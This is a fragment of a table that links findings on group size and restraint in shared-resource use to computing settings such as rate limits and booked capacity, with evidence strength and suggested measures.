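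| Large groups that cannot communicate show less restraint | Capacity or a refilling rate limit with anonymous users | Weak, because the agents were fixed programs with only two actions | Use per agent as the group grows and capacity per agent stays the same |
| Pairs nearly always reach a deal, while larger groups often fail | Capacity that users book in advance | Moderate for the effect of group size, weak for the exact rates | Machine hours that expire while agents negotiate, by number of parties |
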